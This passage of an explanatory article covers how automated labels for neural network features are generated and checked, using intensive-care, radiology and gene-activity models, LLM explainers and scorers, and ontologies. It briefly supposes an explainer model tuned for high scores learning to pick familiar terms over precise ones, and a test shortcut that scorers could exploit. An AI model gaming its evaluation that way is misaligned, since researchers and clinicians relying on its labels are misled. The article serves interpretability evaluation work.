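# Checking automated labels of neural network features against domain experts and ontologies

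## What feature labels are and what it means to validate one

A neural network turns an input, such as a hospital record or a protein sequence, into an output, such as a predicted risk of death, by computing thousands of intermediate numbers. What these numbers represent depends on the network's training on examples and isn't chosen by a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent, and much of their work now produces labels, which are words, phrases or database terms meant to describe what one of these numbers responds to. Software generates labels by the thousand, and someone then has to check them. Almost anyone can do this for everyday subjects, for example by seeing whether a number labeled "dogs" goes up when a picture shows a dog. In medicine and molecular biology, checking a label takes a specialist or a reference work compiled by specialists,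 and either can be wrong.

### A feature in an intensive-care model

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that read 48 hours of intensive-care records. One of them uses 135 variables, such as blood pressure, lactate and insulin doses, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Internally, it represents each measurement, in the context of the others, as a list of 128 numbers. These numbers may not individually match anything a doctor would recognise, because a network can spread one clinical idea over many numbers and use one number for many ideas.

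A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns to rewrite such a list as a few active entries out of a much larger set. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

z = σ(xW + b), x̂ = zV + c

Here x is the network's internal state, W and V are tables of weights, b and c are offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. The SAE reconstructs the state as x̂ from the few nonzero entries, and training reduces the difference between x̂ and x. Each entry of z is a feature. Its value on an input is its activation, and the feature "fires" when its activation passes a set threshold. The SAE in *Glyph* (2026), a system for finding patterns in clinical data, has 8,192 features and keeps only the few highest-scoring ones on each sample. The aim is for each feature to stand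 for one thing, which sparsity encourages but does not guarantee.

The SAE that Yeo and colleagues built has 1,280 features, each of which draws on a few variables over limited parts of a patient's stay. One feature gives weight to total carbon dioxide in the blood, base excess and a type of insulin. In the stays where it is most active, total carbon dioxide stays low and base excess is deeply negative, which together point to too much acid in the blood. A language model labeled the feature "Severe Metabolic Acidosis". The odds of dying are 5.5 times as high for patients in whom it is active as for those in whom it is not.

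Besides SAE entries, labels can describe single neurons and weighted combinations of neurons ("directions"). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats all three the same way because each yields one number per input. The word "feature" can refer to any of them.

Automated labelling began with image-recognition networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared single units of these networks with images in which people had marked objects, materials and colours, and named each unit after the concept it overlapped most. For text, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2, though OpenAI acknowledged that people wrote better ones. Part of the difficulty was that no short name fits some neurons.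 Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. SAE features were easier to name. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied OpenAI's labelling method to them, and in October *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In 2025 and 2026, the work extended to medical images, hospital records and models of single cells.

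### Where labels come from

Models can have too many features for people to label by hand. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted over 107,000 features from two models of gene activity in single cells. A biologist who spent five minutes on each would need more than four working years. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that labelling a million features by machine costs about $200.

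In their method, now the usual one, a language model called the explainer reads 40 short excerpts on which a feature fired, with the responsible words highlighted, and writes a phrase that covers them. *MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma, a medical language model, to name features of a chest X-ray model, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to describe image features. On medical text, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports labels such as "Taste Sensations", for a feature that fires on sentences about nerve damage and lost taste. The label depends a good deal on what the explainer is given. In the intensive-care study, it received each feature's three main variables, up to ten example stays and the odds ratio for death. The odds ratio reflects patients' outcomes, so an explainer that has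 it may well choose a graver name than the measurements alone would justify.

A label can also come from a statistical match instead of a language model. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that most strongly activate each feature and tested whether any group in a biological database contained more of them than expected by chance. One feature's top genes include *MKI67*, *TOP2A*, *CDK1* and *AURKB*, which all take part in cell division, so its label is "mitosis / chromosome segregation". The database fixes the vocabulary in advance, which keeps the labels consistent but limits what they can cover. Bau and colleagues pointed out a similar limit in their image data, where a unit that responds to a meaningful concept will score badly if nobody tagged that concept.

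Finally, a person can look at the examples and write the label. Human labels are the usual, though imperfect, standard of comparison. Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether a label described the image patches that most strongly activated a unit. In the deepest layer tested, the raters accepted 91% of human-written labels and 71% of automatic ones. In the first layer, where units respond to colours and textures, they accepted 82% and 37%. The raters also needed no expertise, because they were judging labels for everyday things such as lamps and stripes.

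### Three claims behind one label

One feature in the intensive-care model was labeled "Cardiogenic Shock". A reader who trusts that label may be trusting any of three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The *firing claim* is that the label predicts which inputs activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues define a good explanation as one that lets a reader tell which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. In their toy example, a neuron fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" covers the dogs and cats but also the other three animals, while "dog" covers only pictures that activate the neuron but leaves out the cats. Only "pet" includes the dogs and cats and excludes the rest. Automatic scores, in which a second language model tries to predict activations from the label, test only this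 claim.

The *domain claim* is that the label uses the field's concepts as the field uses them. Shock means that the circulation is failing to supply the body's tissues, which can result from severe infection or blood loss, among other causes. The medical thesaurus entry that Rush University reproduces defines cardiogenic shock as shock from reduced cardiac output in heart disease, so using that label implies a specific cause. When four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the intensive-care labels, labels of this kind were among those they rated low, because the variables behind the feature could not distinguish one type of shock from another.

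The *role claim* is that the feature does what its name suggests in the network's computation. In this example, that means the model raises its estimate of the risk of death because it has detected a failing heart. Observing when a feature fires cannot settle this. Liu and Deng distinguish what a feature reads from the network, which determines whether it fires, from what it writes back, which affects everything downstream. Researchers test what a feature writes through ablation, setting the feature to zero while leaving the rest of the network alone and measuring how the output changes.

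A label can predict when a feature fires and still fail a check against domain knowledge. Another feature in the same model responds to slow capillary refill, high lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure. Its label, "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia", is clumsy but stays close to the measurements. If the explainer had written "cardiogenic shock" instead, a language model scoring the label would probably have associated it with high lactate and such drugs, so it would have predicted the activations fairly well and the label would have scored highly. A cardiologist would still object that the evidence doesn't support a cardiac cause, though the label could be right. The network mixes information from all 135 variables before the SAE receives it, so the feature could in principle fire more often in patients with a cardiac cause even if its three main variables don't show this. Comparing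 how often it fires in patients with a confirmed cardiac cause and in patients with sepsis would test whether it does.

The acidosis feature could fail in the opposite way. "Severe metabolic acidosis" is a proper diagnosis, and low carbon dioxide with a negative base excess is the right evidence for it. But the feature also gives weight to insulin. Yeo and colleagues think this may only reflect how often diabetic patients have acidosis in these data. If so, the feature might also respond to diabetic patients whose blood chemistry is only mildly abnormal, and the label would mispredict those cases. Example stays would not reveal the problem because they come from the top of the feature's range.

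The odds ratio of 5.5 links the feature to patients' deaths, not to the model's predictions, so it isn't evidence for the role claim. In the same study's ablations, removing the 26 concepts ranked most important changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 concepts removed in random order. This is decent evidence that the ranking finds influential features, but it doesn't show whether any one of them has the influence its name implies.

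Studies of language models have measured the same split. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, keeping only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored as well explained. The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that their labels picked out, and the labels picked out half of the cases on which the neurons fired. A network can encode a concept without using it, and intervening on these neurons produced no evidence that they had a causal role in handling the concepts in their labels. Paulo and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a feature that makes a language model produce words about reputation but fires on inputs that have no simple description. A label for that effect would be accurate but would do poorly on any test of firing.

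The number of claims that must hold depends on how the label is used. Someone searching a database for similar patients needs only the firing claim to hold, provided nobody reads the label as a diagnosis, while a doctor who reads "high risk, because of cardiogenic shock" needs all three to hold.

### What counts as an ontology

Expert time is scarce, so many studies check the domain claim, or try to secure it in advance, by tying labels to an ontology. An ontology is a formal vocabulary in which every term has an identifier and defined relations to other terms. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology in use in more than eighty countries, is one. The relation that gives it its shape is "is a", meaning "is a kind of". Following these links upward from the disputed label, Find-A-Code's *Cardiogenic shock 89138009* lists:

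cardiogenic shock → shock → acute disease → disease → clinical finding

Each step in the chain holds for every case, so a patient with cardiogenic shock has shock and has an acute disease. This inheritance runs only one way, since most acute diseases are not shock. If a checker finds that the evidence doesn't support the label "cardiogenic shock", it may still support "shock", in which case the original label was too specific. Labeling the same feature "viral pneumonia" would be a different and worse mistake.

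A term can have several parents, as SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model* explains, and cardiogenic shock also falls under disorders of the cardiovascular system by another path. Terms can also be linked by relations other than "is a". SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics* gives the example of viral pneumonia, which has a "causative agent" link to virus and a "finding site" link to lung tissue. Only some links imply that whatever belongs to one term also belongs to the term above it. In the Gene Ontology, the main vocabulary for what genes and their products do, a protein with tyrosine kinase activity also has kinase activity, because the first is a kind of the second. But a protein involved in a process that *regulates* glycolysis does not necessarily take part in glycolysis, so software that follows every link in the same way will assign false labels.

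The Gene Ontology provides a vocabulary of terms, and a separate annotation database records which terms curators or programs have assigned to particular genes. According to Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, each record links one gene product to one term and cites a reference and a type of evidence, but a missing record does not mean that the function is absent. A match between a feature and a Gene Ontology term therefore depends on both the vocabulary and the annotations, either of which can be incomplete. Both also change because editors constantly revise the ontology.

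Papers on feature labels use "ontology" more loosely. Kendiukhov applies it to five resources, of which only the Gene Ontology fits the description above. KEGG and Reactome are chiefly collections of pathways, the chains of reactions and signals through which molecules act on one another. Gene Ontology's *Ontology Documentation* warns that its "biological processes" are not equivalent to pathways, because the ontology does not try to represent their dynamics or dependencies. STRING records which proteins interact, and TRRUST records which genes a regulatory protein controls. Kendiukhov found a significant "ontology annotation" for 52.4% of the features in Geneformer, one of the two models studied, but a match in any of the five resources counted. Some of those features may match only a set of interacting proteins, which is a real finding about the feature but does not provide a defined concept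 for naming it.

The intensive-care study uses the word "ontology" most loosely. Its "clinical ontology mapping" is a table that sorts the 135 variables into ten groups, such as respiratory, renal and "other", which includes both height and vomiting. Lactate appears under both cardiovascular and metabolic. The table has no definitions and no "is a" links between clinical concepts, so a label can't inherit anything from it. The SAE was also trained to keep each feature within a single group, so the fact that most features do is weak evidence that their names are right.

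## Generating a label with a language model and scoring it automatically

Software can test whether a label correctly describes where a feature fires without needing a specialist, because it can look up the feature's activity on any input. A second language model, the scorer, uses the explainer's label to predict where the feature fires. The label's auto-interpretability score measures how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity.

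### Choosing inputs and writing the label

The procedure starts by running the network over a large body of text and recording every activation. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% of the features in a typical layer never fired on this text, so they could not be labeled. The share fell to about 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature for a rare disease may well never fire on general web text, which is one reason to collect activations from medical records or papers when the labels are meant for medicine.

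The next step is to choose examples for the explainer, and this choice affects the label. On average in the study, examples from the whole range of activations gave better labels than the strongest activations alone. One feature responds to "buffer" and similar words, but also to "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the strongest activations, the explainer wrote a label about things that separate or protect, which got a detection score of 0.74. Given the wider sample, it added the colloquial words and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample gave a worse label. The top examples were about food, and the label based on them scored 0.89. The label from the wider sample was a vague phrase about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

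Explainers now get more evidence than this. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.5 the five strongest examples and five random ones, along with the ten tokens that the feature most promotes in the model's output and the ten it most suppresses. GPT-5.5 also rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and it may answer "Uninterpretable". The option to give that answer matters in specialist fields, because an explainer that has to produce a label will probably produce a plausible one even for a feature it cannot interpret.

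### Five scores

The test should use inputs that the explainer has not seen. Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. They compared five scores, each of which requires the scorer to do a different task. Suppose the label is "taste sensations" and one excerpt is "the patient lost all taste after surgery".

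*Simulation*, the score OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, asks for a predicted activation on every token. A good prediction here would be high on "taste" and near zero elsewhere. The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *â* over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² · Σ(â − mean â)²]

A perfect match gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations give about 0.

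In *detection*, the scorer only has to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in the excerpt, not which word is responsible.

*Fuzzing* tests whether marked tokens fit the label. The software marks the tokens on which the feature fired in activating excerpts, and it marks arbitrary tokens in non-activating excerpts. The scorer should accept our excerpt with "taste" marked and reject an excerpt about hospital parking with "ticket" marked.

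*Embedding* scoring uses a small encoder instead of prompting a language model. The encoder turns the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the label's list and the excerpt's list is the prediction. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

*Surprisal* scoring measures how much more probable a language model finds the excerpt after reading the label than after reading a dummy description, "Various unrelated sentences":

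log p(excerpt | label) − log p(excerpt | dummy)

This difference should be larger for excerpts that activate the feature, and the score is again an AUROC.

Cost has influenced which of these scoring methods people use. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. Embedding would cost about $50. They also proposed a score for how well a label describes a feature's effect on the model's output, which is relevant to the role claim.

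### A detection score worked through

Suppose a scorer receives the label "taste sensations" and 20 excerpts, ten of which activate the feature. It marks nine of the activating excerpts and three of the others as matching the label.

| | Scorer says yes | Scorer says no |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 9 | 1 |
| Feature does not fire | 3 | 7 |

The scorer is right on 16 of 20 excerpts, so its accuracy is 0.80. If its judgments about the text are sound, nine of the ten excerpts that activate the feature contain the concept (precision 0.90), and the feature fires on nine of the twelve excerpts that contain it (recall 0.75). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.82. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead takes the harmonic mean of the share of active excerpts accepted and the share of inactive excerpts rejected, which here gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 / 1.6 = 0.79. Small differences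 between papers' scores may therefore come only from the choice of formula.

A larger problem is that half of the test excerpts activate the feature, whereas most features in the Paulo study fire on less than 0.1% of the text. Suppose ours fires on ten of every 10,000 excerpts. At the same error rates, the scorer would mark nine of these and about 3,000 of the rest as matching the label, so the feature would fire on only 0.3% of the marked excerpts. A label can therefore be far too broad and still score 0.80 on a balanced test.

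### What it means when two scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 labels of features in the language model Gemma 2 9B. The rank correlations between them were:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

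Simulation and fuzzing depend on finding the right token, while detection, embedding and surprisal depend more on recognising the right kind of passage. Fuzzing and detection scores still agree fairly well (0.73), but detection and simulation scores agree much less (0.44), so a label may rank high on one of those two and low on the other.

One feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and the feature fires on "is" in phrases such as "is technically correct syntax". When the verb was marked in fuzzing, the scorer could match it to the label. Detection marks no words, and there the scorer rejected some activating sentences and accepted non-activating ones that contained a linking verb, such as one about preventive spending being "better in the long run". The label describes the kind of word but not what distinguishes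 the sentences in which the feature fires.

The same thing could easily happen with clinical text. A feature might fire on "no" only where a radiology report rules out a collapsed lung. The label "negation" would score well on fuzzing, because the scorer would mostly be telling a marked "no" from arbitrary marked words, but it would score badly on detection, because nearly every radiology report contains a negation. Someone who saw only the fuzzing score would not notice that the label leaves out the collapsed lung, which is the part a radiologist would care about.

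Scores for the same label can also conflict for other reasons. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it doesn't specify which part of the address activates the feature. A label about words of movement and sequence scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. It matched the general subject of the passages, but the scorer predicted activations on the wrong words. The scoring method can also cause a low score. A label about conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus", but only 0.43 on embedding. Sentences that contain "plus" can be about anything, so an encoder that compares meanings has little information to use.

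### Scoring practice in 2026

Most methods still rely on detection, and some recent studies make it harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its test excerpts from different articles than those used to generate the labels. Besides random inactive excerpts, it includes up to 50 on which the feature is inactive but another feature with similar output weights is active. A label that is only approximately right should fail on these. Two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and score the other's. The scorer gives graded answers, from which the study computes an AUROC.

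*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these scores are by scoring roughly 250 features in each of two language models and changing one part of the procedure at a time. The study measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it and values near 0 mean almost none. Rewording the labels gave values of 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Drawing a new random sample of activating examples reduced the values for detection to 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores moved much less. In the smaller model, mean detection stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four bodies of text. Averages are therefore good enough for describing a whole set of labels, but a single detection score is weak evidence about one label, which is what a doctor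 usually wants to know about.

Test sets can also leak answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and scores. The site had cut most activating excerpts so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. There was no sign that the language models used this shortcut, though only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. Even so, the models' score is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label does better, and Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score. In the current version of the software that Paulo and colleagues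 released, the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test excerpts for each feature. Researchers who use it need to check that the explainer has not seen their held-out inputs. The next section covers whether scores fall when the label is wrong or when the network has learned nothing.

### Patients instead of sentences

Detection carries over most easily to specialist data. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical document search, also asks the scorer whether a feature will fire on a given text. *Glyph*, which covers 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans, differs more from the original setting because each feature takes one value for a whole scan, radiology report or set of laboratory results. There are no tokens to mark, so fuzzing and simulation cannot provide a second score.

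For each feature, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the data of 20 patients with high activations and 20 with activations at or near zero, and describes in one sentence what characterises the first group. Including the second group helps it leave out things that all the patients share. To test the label, a language model uses it to sort 40 new patients, shown in random order, after being told that exactly half belong to the group it describes. *Glyph* counts a feature as interpretable if at least 75% of the patients are sorted correctly. A scorer that picked 20 patients at random would reach this threshold about once in 500 attempts, so few of the passes are due to luck.

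The system labeled only the 397 features that predicted some future disease. Of the labels for features from radiology reports, 88.6% passed on new patients from the same hospital. At two outside institutions, 76.6% and 86.7% of the labels passed. Testing at outside institutions is a stronger check than most studies of language models include, because a label that depended on one hospital's writing style would tend to fail elsewhere.

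Only 52.5% of the image features passed. The explainer and scorer worked from the radiology reports that accompanied the scans, so they could use only what radiologists had written down. One feature that failed, I76, was associated with later sepsis. When radiologists looked at the scans themselves, they found severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The automated method missed this pattern because the reports did not consistently mention it. A low score in a specialist field may therefore reflect gaps in the text given to the explainer rather than the lack of a recognisable meaning in the feature.

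A label that names too specific a cause, as "cardiogenic shock" may have done, could still pass, because patients in whom a feature is inactive can differ from those in whom it is active in many ways at once. In a hospital, the most obvious difference is often how ill they are. *Glyph* suggests comparing each feature with its neighbours and with clinically similar patients in whom it is inactive, but leaves this to future work.

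Such comparisons would also help with duplicate labels. In one of *Glyph*'s lists of risk factors for heart attack, two different laboratory features are both labeled "Low serum albumin". McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that duplicates are common even when people write the labels. Of 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were called "plural nouns". Detection can give all of them high scores because it doesn't test how one feature differs from another. McCann's remedy is to pair a feature with one that fires on similar texts, collect texts on which only one of the two fires, and test whether the scorer can use the label to tell which feature fired on each text. Two features called "Low serum albumin" would then score about 0.5 against each other. Sharing a label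 may be acceptable when the goal is to find patients with low albumin, but not when claiming that a particular feature predicts heart attacks because of low albumin.

### Do medical SAEs give better labels?

Training the SAE on text from a single field is another way to get more specific labels. An SAE has a limited number of features, and one trained on general text uses many of them for patterns common to all kinds of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs trained on general text, at the same layer of the same Gemma models. The medical SAEs captured roughly 15 to 20% more of the variation in the model's internal state on medical text, and the study reports higher automated scores for their labels.

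The labels it lists for the medical SAE, such as "Infectious Mononucleosis" and "Femur in Orthopedic Injuries", are more clinical than those for GemmaScope, such as "The term 'often'" and "Articles 'a' and 'an'". But the ten medical SAE labels have an average F1 of 0.95, and so do the nine GemmaScope labels. F1 measures how well a label predicts a feature's activations, and activations on "a" and "an" are very easy to predict. The evidence that the medical SAE's features are more specific therefore comes from reading the labels, and these selected examples don't show how common such features are.

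High scores on medical text may not require medical knowledge. Both excerpts given for the mononucleosis feature, which scored a perfect 1.00, contain the word "mononucleosis", so a scorer could match the word without knowing anything about the disease. The label "Lapse Feature" has an F1 of 0.97, and its examples concern prolapse of the mitral valve and of the uterus. The feature probably responds to the letters "lapse" at the end of "prolapse". That would make the label a fair description of when the feature fires, although no doctor would recognise it as a medical concept.

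### When the explainer and the scorer share a gap

Scoring a label with a language model works best when the model's errors are unrelated to the explainer's, but in a specialist field they may well be related. For example, a feature might fire on notes about sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection, and the explainer might confuse sepsis with bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and label the feature "bacteremia". The test has 20 notes about sepsis, only eight of which report bacteria in the blood, and 20 notes about other things. A scorer with the same confusion accepts all 20 sepsis notes and rejects the rest, so the label gets a perfect score. An infectious-disease specialist accepts only the eight. Her answers match the feature on 28 of the 40 notes, giving the label a score of 0.70, which would fail *Glyph*'s threshold.

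Current models would probably not confuse these two terms. The risk is greater for distinctions that few people write about, where different models have learned from the same small literature or the same loose usage in popular sources. A good label can also get a low score if the explainer correctly uses a rare term that the scorer can't interpret. An explainer tuned to earn high scores would then learn to use familiar terms instead of precise ones.

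Using models from two companies, as the Qwen and Mistral study does, guards against the quirks of either model, but less against mistakes that both learned from similar training text. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama and Claude gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels, which could happen if both were right or if both shared the same gaps.

Errors in existing labels can also pass into new ones. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's output weights, without example texts. They trained it on machine-written labels from Neuronpedia and scored it by how often its labels agreed with others from the same source. The best version agreed on 56% of features in a broad sample with high-quality reference labels. Meng and colleagues note that agreement does not establish that a label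 is correct, and reproducing a mistaken reference label would raise the model's score.

*MedSAE*, which ranks its chest X-ray features by detection accuracy, concludes that medical experts still need to check the labels for clinical relevance and safety. The existing tests could reduce that work. For a small sample of features, a specialist could use each label to sort the same 40 shuffled patients that *Glyph* gives to a language model. Where her score is very different from the model's, the two are interpreting the label differently, and those labels are most worth her time.

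## Checking that the score can detect a wrong label

A high score is evidence for a label only if a wrong label would have scored lower. Researchers can test this by making a good label worse on purpose and scoring it again, but several widely used scores barely change in this test.

### Comparing activations with concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues use one framework, *NeuronEval*, to describe the evaluations in 19 existing studies, dividing each into the same parts. The activation vector *a* lists the feature's value on every input in a test set. The concept vector *c* lists whether each of those inputs contains the concept named in the label. A metric then turns the two vectors into a single score. The concept vector can come from existing annotations, human raters, or a language model's judgments, as in the scoring methods of the previous section.

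Several metrics need lists of ones and zeros, so researchers set the highest activations (the top 5%, say) to 1 and the rest to 0. Let |a| be the number of inputs on which the feature fires, |c| the number that contain the concept, and a·c the number for which both are true. Then

precision = a·c / |a|

recall = a·c / |c|

IoU = a·c / (|a| + |c| − a·c)

F1 = 2(a·c) / (|a| + |c|)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank labels in the same order. The correlation r has the same formula as in simulation scoring, with *c* in place of the predicted activations. It also works on the original, graded activations.

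The paper treats the label as a prediction of the activation, so what it calls "recall" is called precision below, and vice versa.

### A label that is too broad and one that is too narrow

Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 1,000 clinical notes, exactly those that describe a pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lungs). The label "cardiovascular disease" fits 200 notes, including all 20. The label "postoperative pulmonary embolism" fits only eight of the 20.

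| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 | r | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Postoperative pulmonary embolism | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Precision alone can't show that the broad label is wrong, because every note on which the feature fires describes a cardiovascular disease. Studies that show experts only a feature's top examples and ask whether the label fits them therefore have this weakness, since they measure only precision. Recall alone can't rule out the narrow label, which gets a perfect score. The correct label scores well above both on IoU, F1 and correlation.

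The last column gives the expected accuracy on a balanced test, which can pass labels that are far too broad, as the previous section explained. Here the broad label would easily clear *Glyph*'s 75% threshold, while the narrow label would fail despite being closer to the truth by IoU. Switching to F1 doesn't help if the sample stays balanced, because the broad label would then score 0.92.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that weighting the sample back to its natural proportions would remove the bias. If a test uses 20 of the 980 non-activating notes, each one represents 49. About four of the 20 will concern cardiovascular disease, which implies roughly 196 such notes in the full set and an IoU of 0.09. The estimate is rough, since drawing two such notes instead of four would give 0.17, but either value is low enough to reject the label.

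### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this reasoning into two tests that work for any metric. The missing-labels test takes the correct concept vector and changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes 0s to 1s at random until the vector has about twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall after either change. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units.

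The study ran both tests on real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. Of the 18 metrics, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies). For real units, the scores fell this often:

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
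|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Accuracy, averaged over active and inactive inputs | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature fires on one input in 1,000. Expanding a perfect label to cover twice as many inputs makes it wrong on only one input in 1,000, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.999, whereas IoU falls to 0.5 however rare the concept is. SAE features are designed to fire rarely, and most diagnoses are also rare.

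Two rows of the table cover metrics in common use. A balanced detection test estimates average accuracy over active and inactive inputs, which often misses labels that are too broad. Correlation is among the best metrics on a random sample of inputs, but it fails when half the sample consists of the strongest activations. OpenAI scored its labels for GPT-2 using correlation on this kind of mixed sample.

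Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations can make its scores unreliable, while correlation is unaffected. Correlation was also best at scoring correct labels above incorrect ones in a separate comparison on units whose function the researchers already knew.

Metrics that use only ones and zeros also ignore how strongly a feature fires. A feature might fire strongly on large clots and weakly on small ones, and a label that reversed the two would get the same IoU as the correct label. *NeuronEval*'s tests don't cover this mistake. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests for it directly with 80 synthetic features, each with one correct label and one that reverses which inputs should activate the feature more strongly.

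Nor can a good metric correct the scorer's own misunderstandings of a term, which go straight into the concept vector.

### Choosing wrong labels that are hard to reject

Real mistakes usually involve meaningful categories rather than random additions and deletions, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image model with categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database with "is a kind of" links. They used the smallest parent category as the overly broad label and the largest child category as the overly narrow one. The same five metrics passed.

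A medical ontology can supply wrong labels in the same way. A label drawn at random for the embolism feature might be "hip fracture", which would fit almost none of the 20 notes, so nearly any score would reject it. "Cardiovascular disease" would also score higher than "hip fracture", so beating a random label is little evidence that a label is specific enough. Comparing a label with its parent term tests whether it could be broader, and comparing it with a child term tests whether it should be narrower. Terms with the same parent test the remaining details. For "cardiogenic shock", a useful alternative would be "septic shock", because the clinicians who rated the original label objected to the cause it named.

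Wesp and colleagues tested the descriptions of their medical-image features against random alternatives. They gave MedGemma five images that strongly activate a feature and five descriptions, one of that feature and four chosen at random from other features. MedGemma ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another. Guessing would average 20 of 100.

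This shows that the descriptions are informative, but the test was fairly easy. The images came from CT and MRI scans of the whole body, so many of the random descriptions probably named a different body part or type of scan. The judge also saw the images MedGemma had used to write the description, and the 100 features were those whose top images had the most consistent anatomy.

Replacing the random descriptions with ontology terms would make the test harder, but it would not be enough. Every image of a liver is also an image of an abdominal organ, so the judge cannot tell from activating images alone that "abdominal organ" is too broad. The judge also needs inputs that fit the parent term but do not activate the feature. In the embolism example, these are the 180 notes about other cardiovascular diseases. If all 20 non-activating test notes came from this group, "cardiovascular disease"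 would score 0.50 instead of 0.91, while "pulmonary embolism" would still score 1.

However, an ontology won't suggest every plausible mistake. The feature might instead respond to reports of a scan that doctors order when they suspect an embolism, and no "is a" link connects the scan to the disease. Someone who knows how clinicians write notes would have to propose that alternative label.

### Does the feature fire on new examples?

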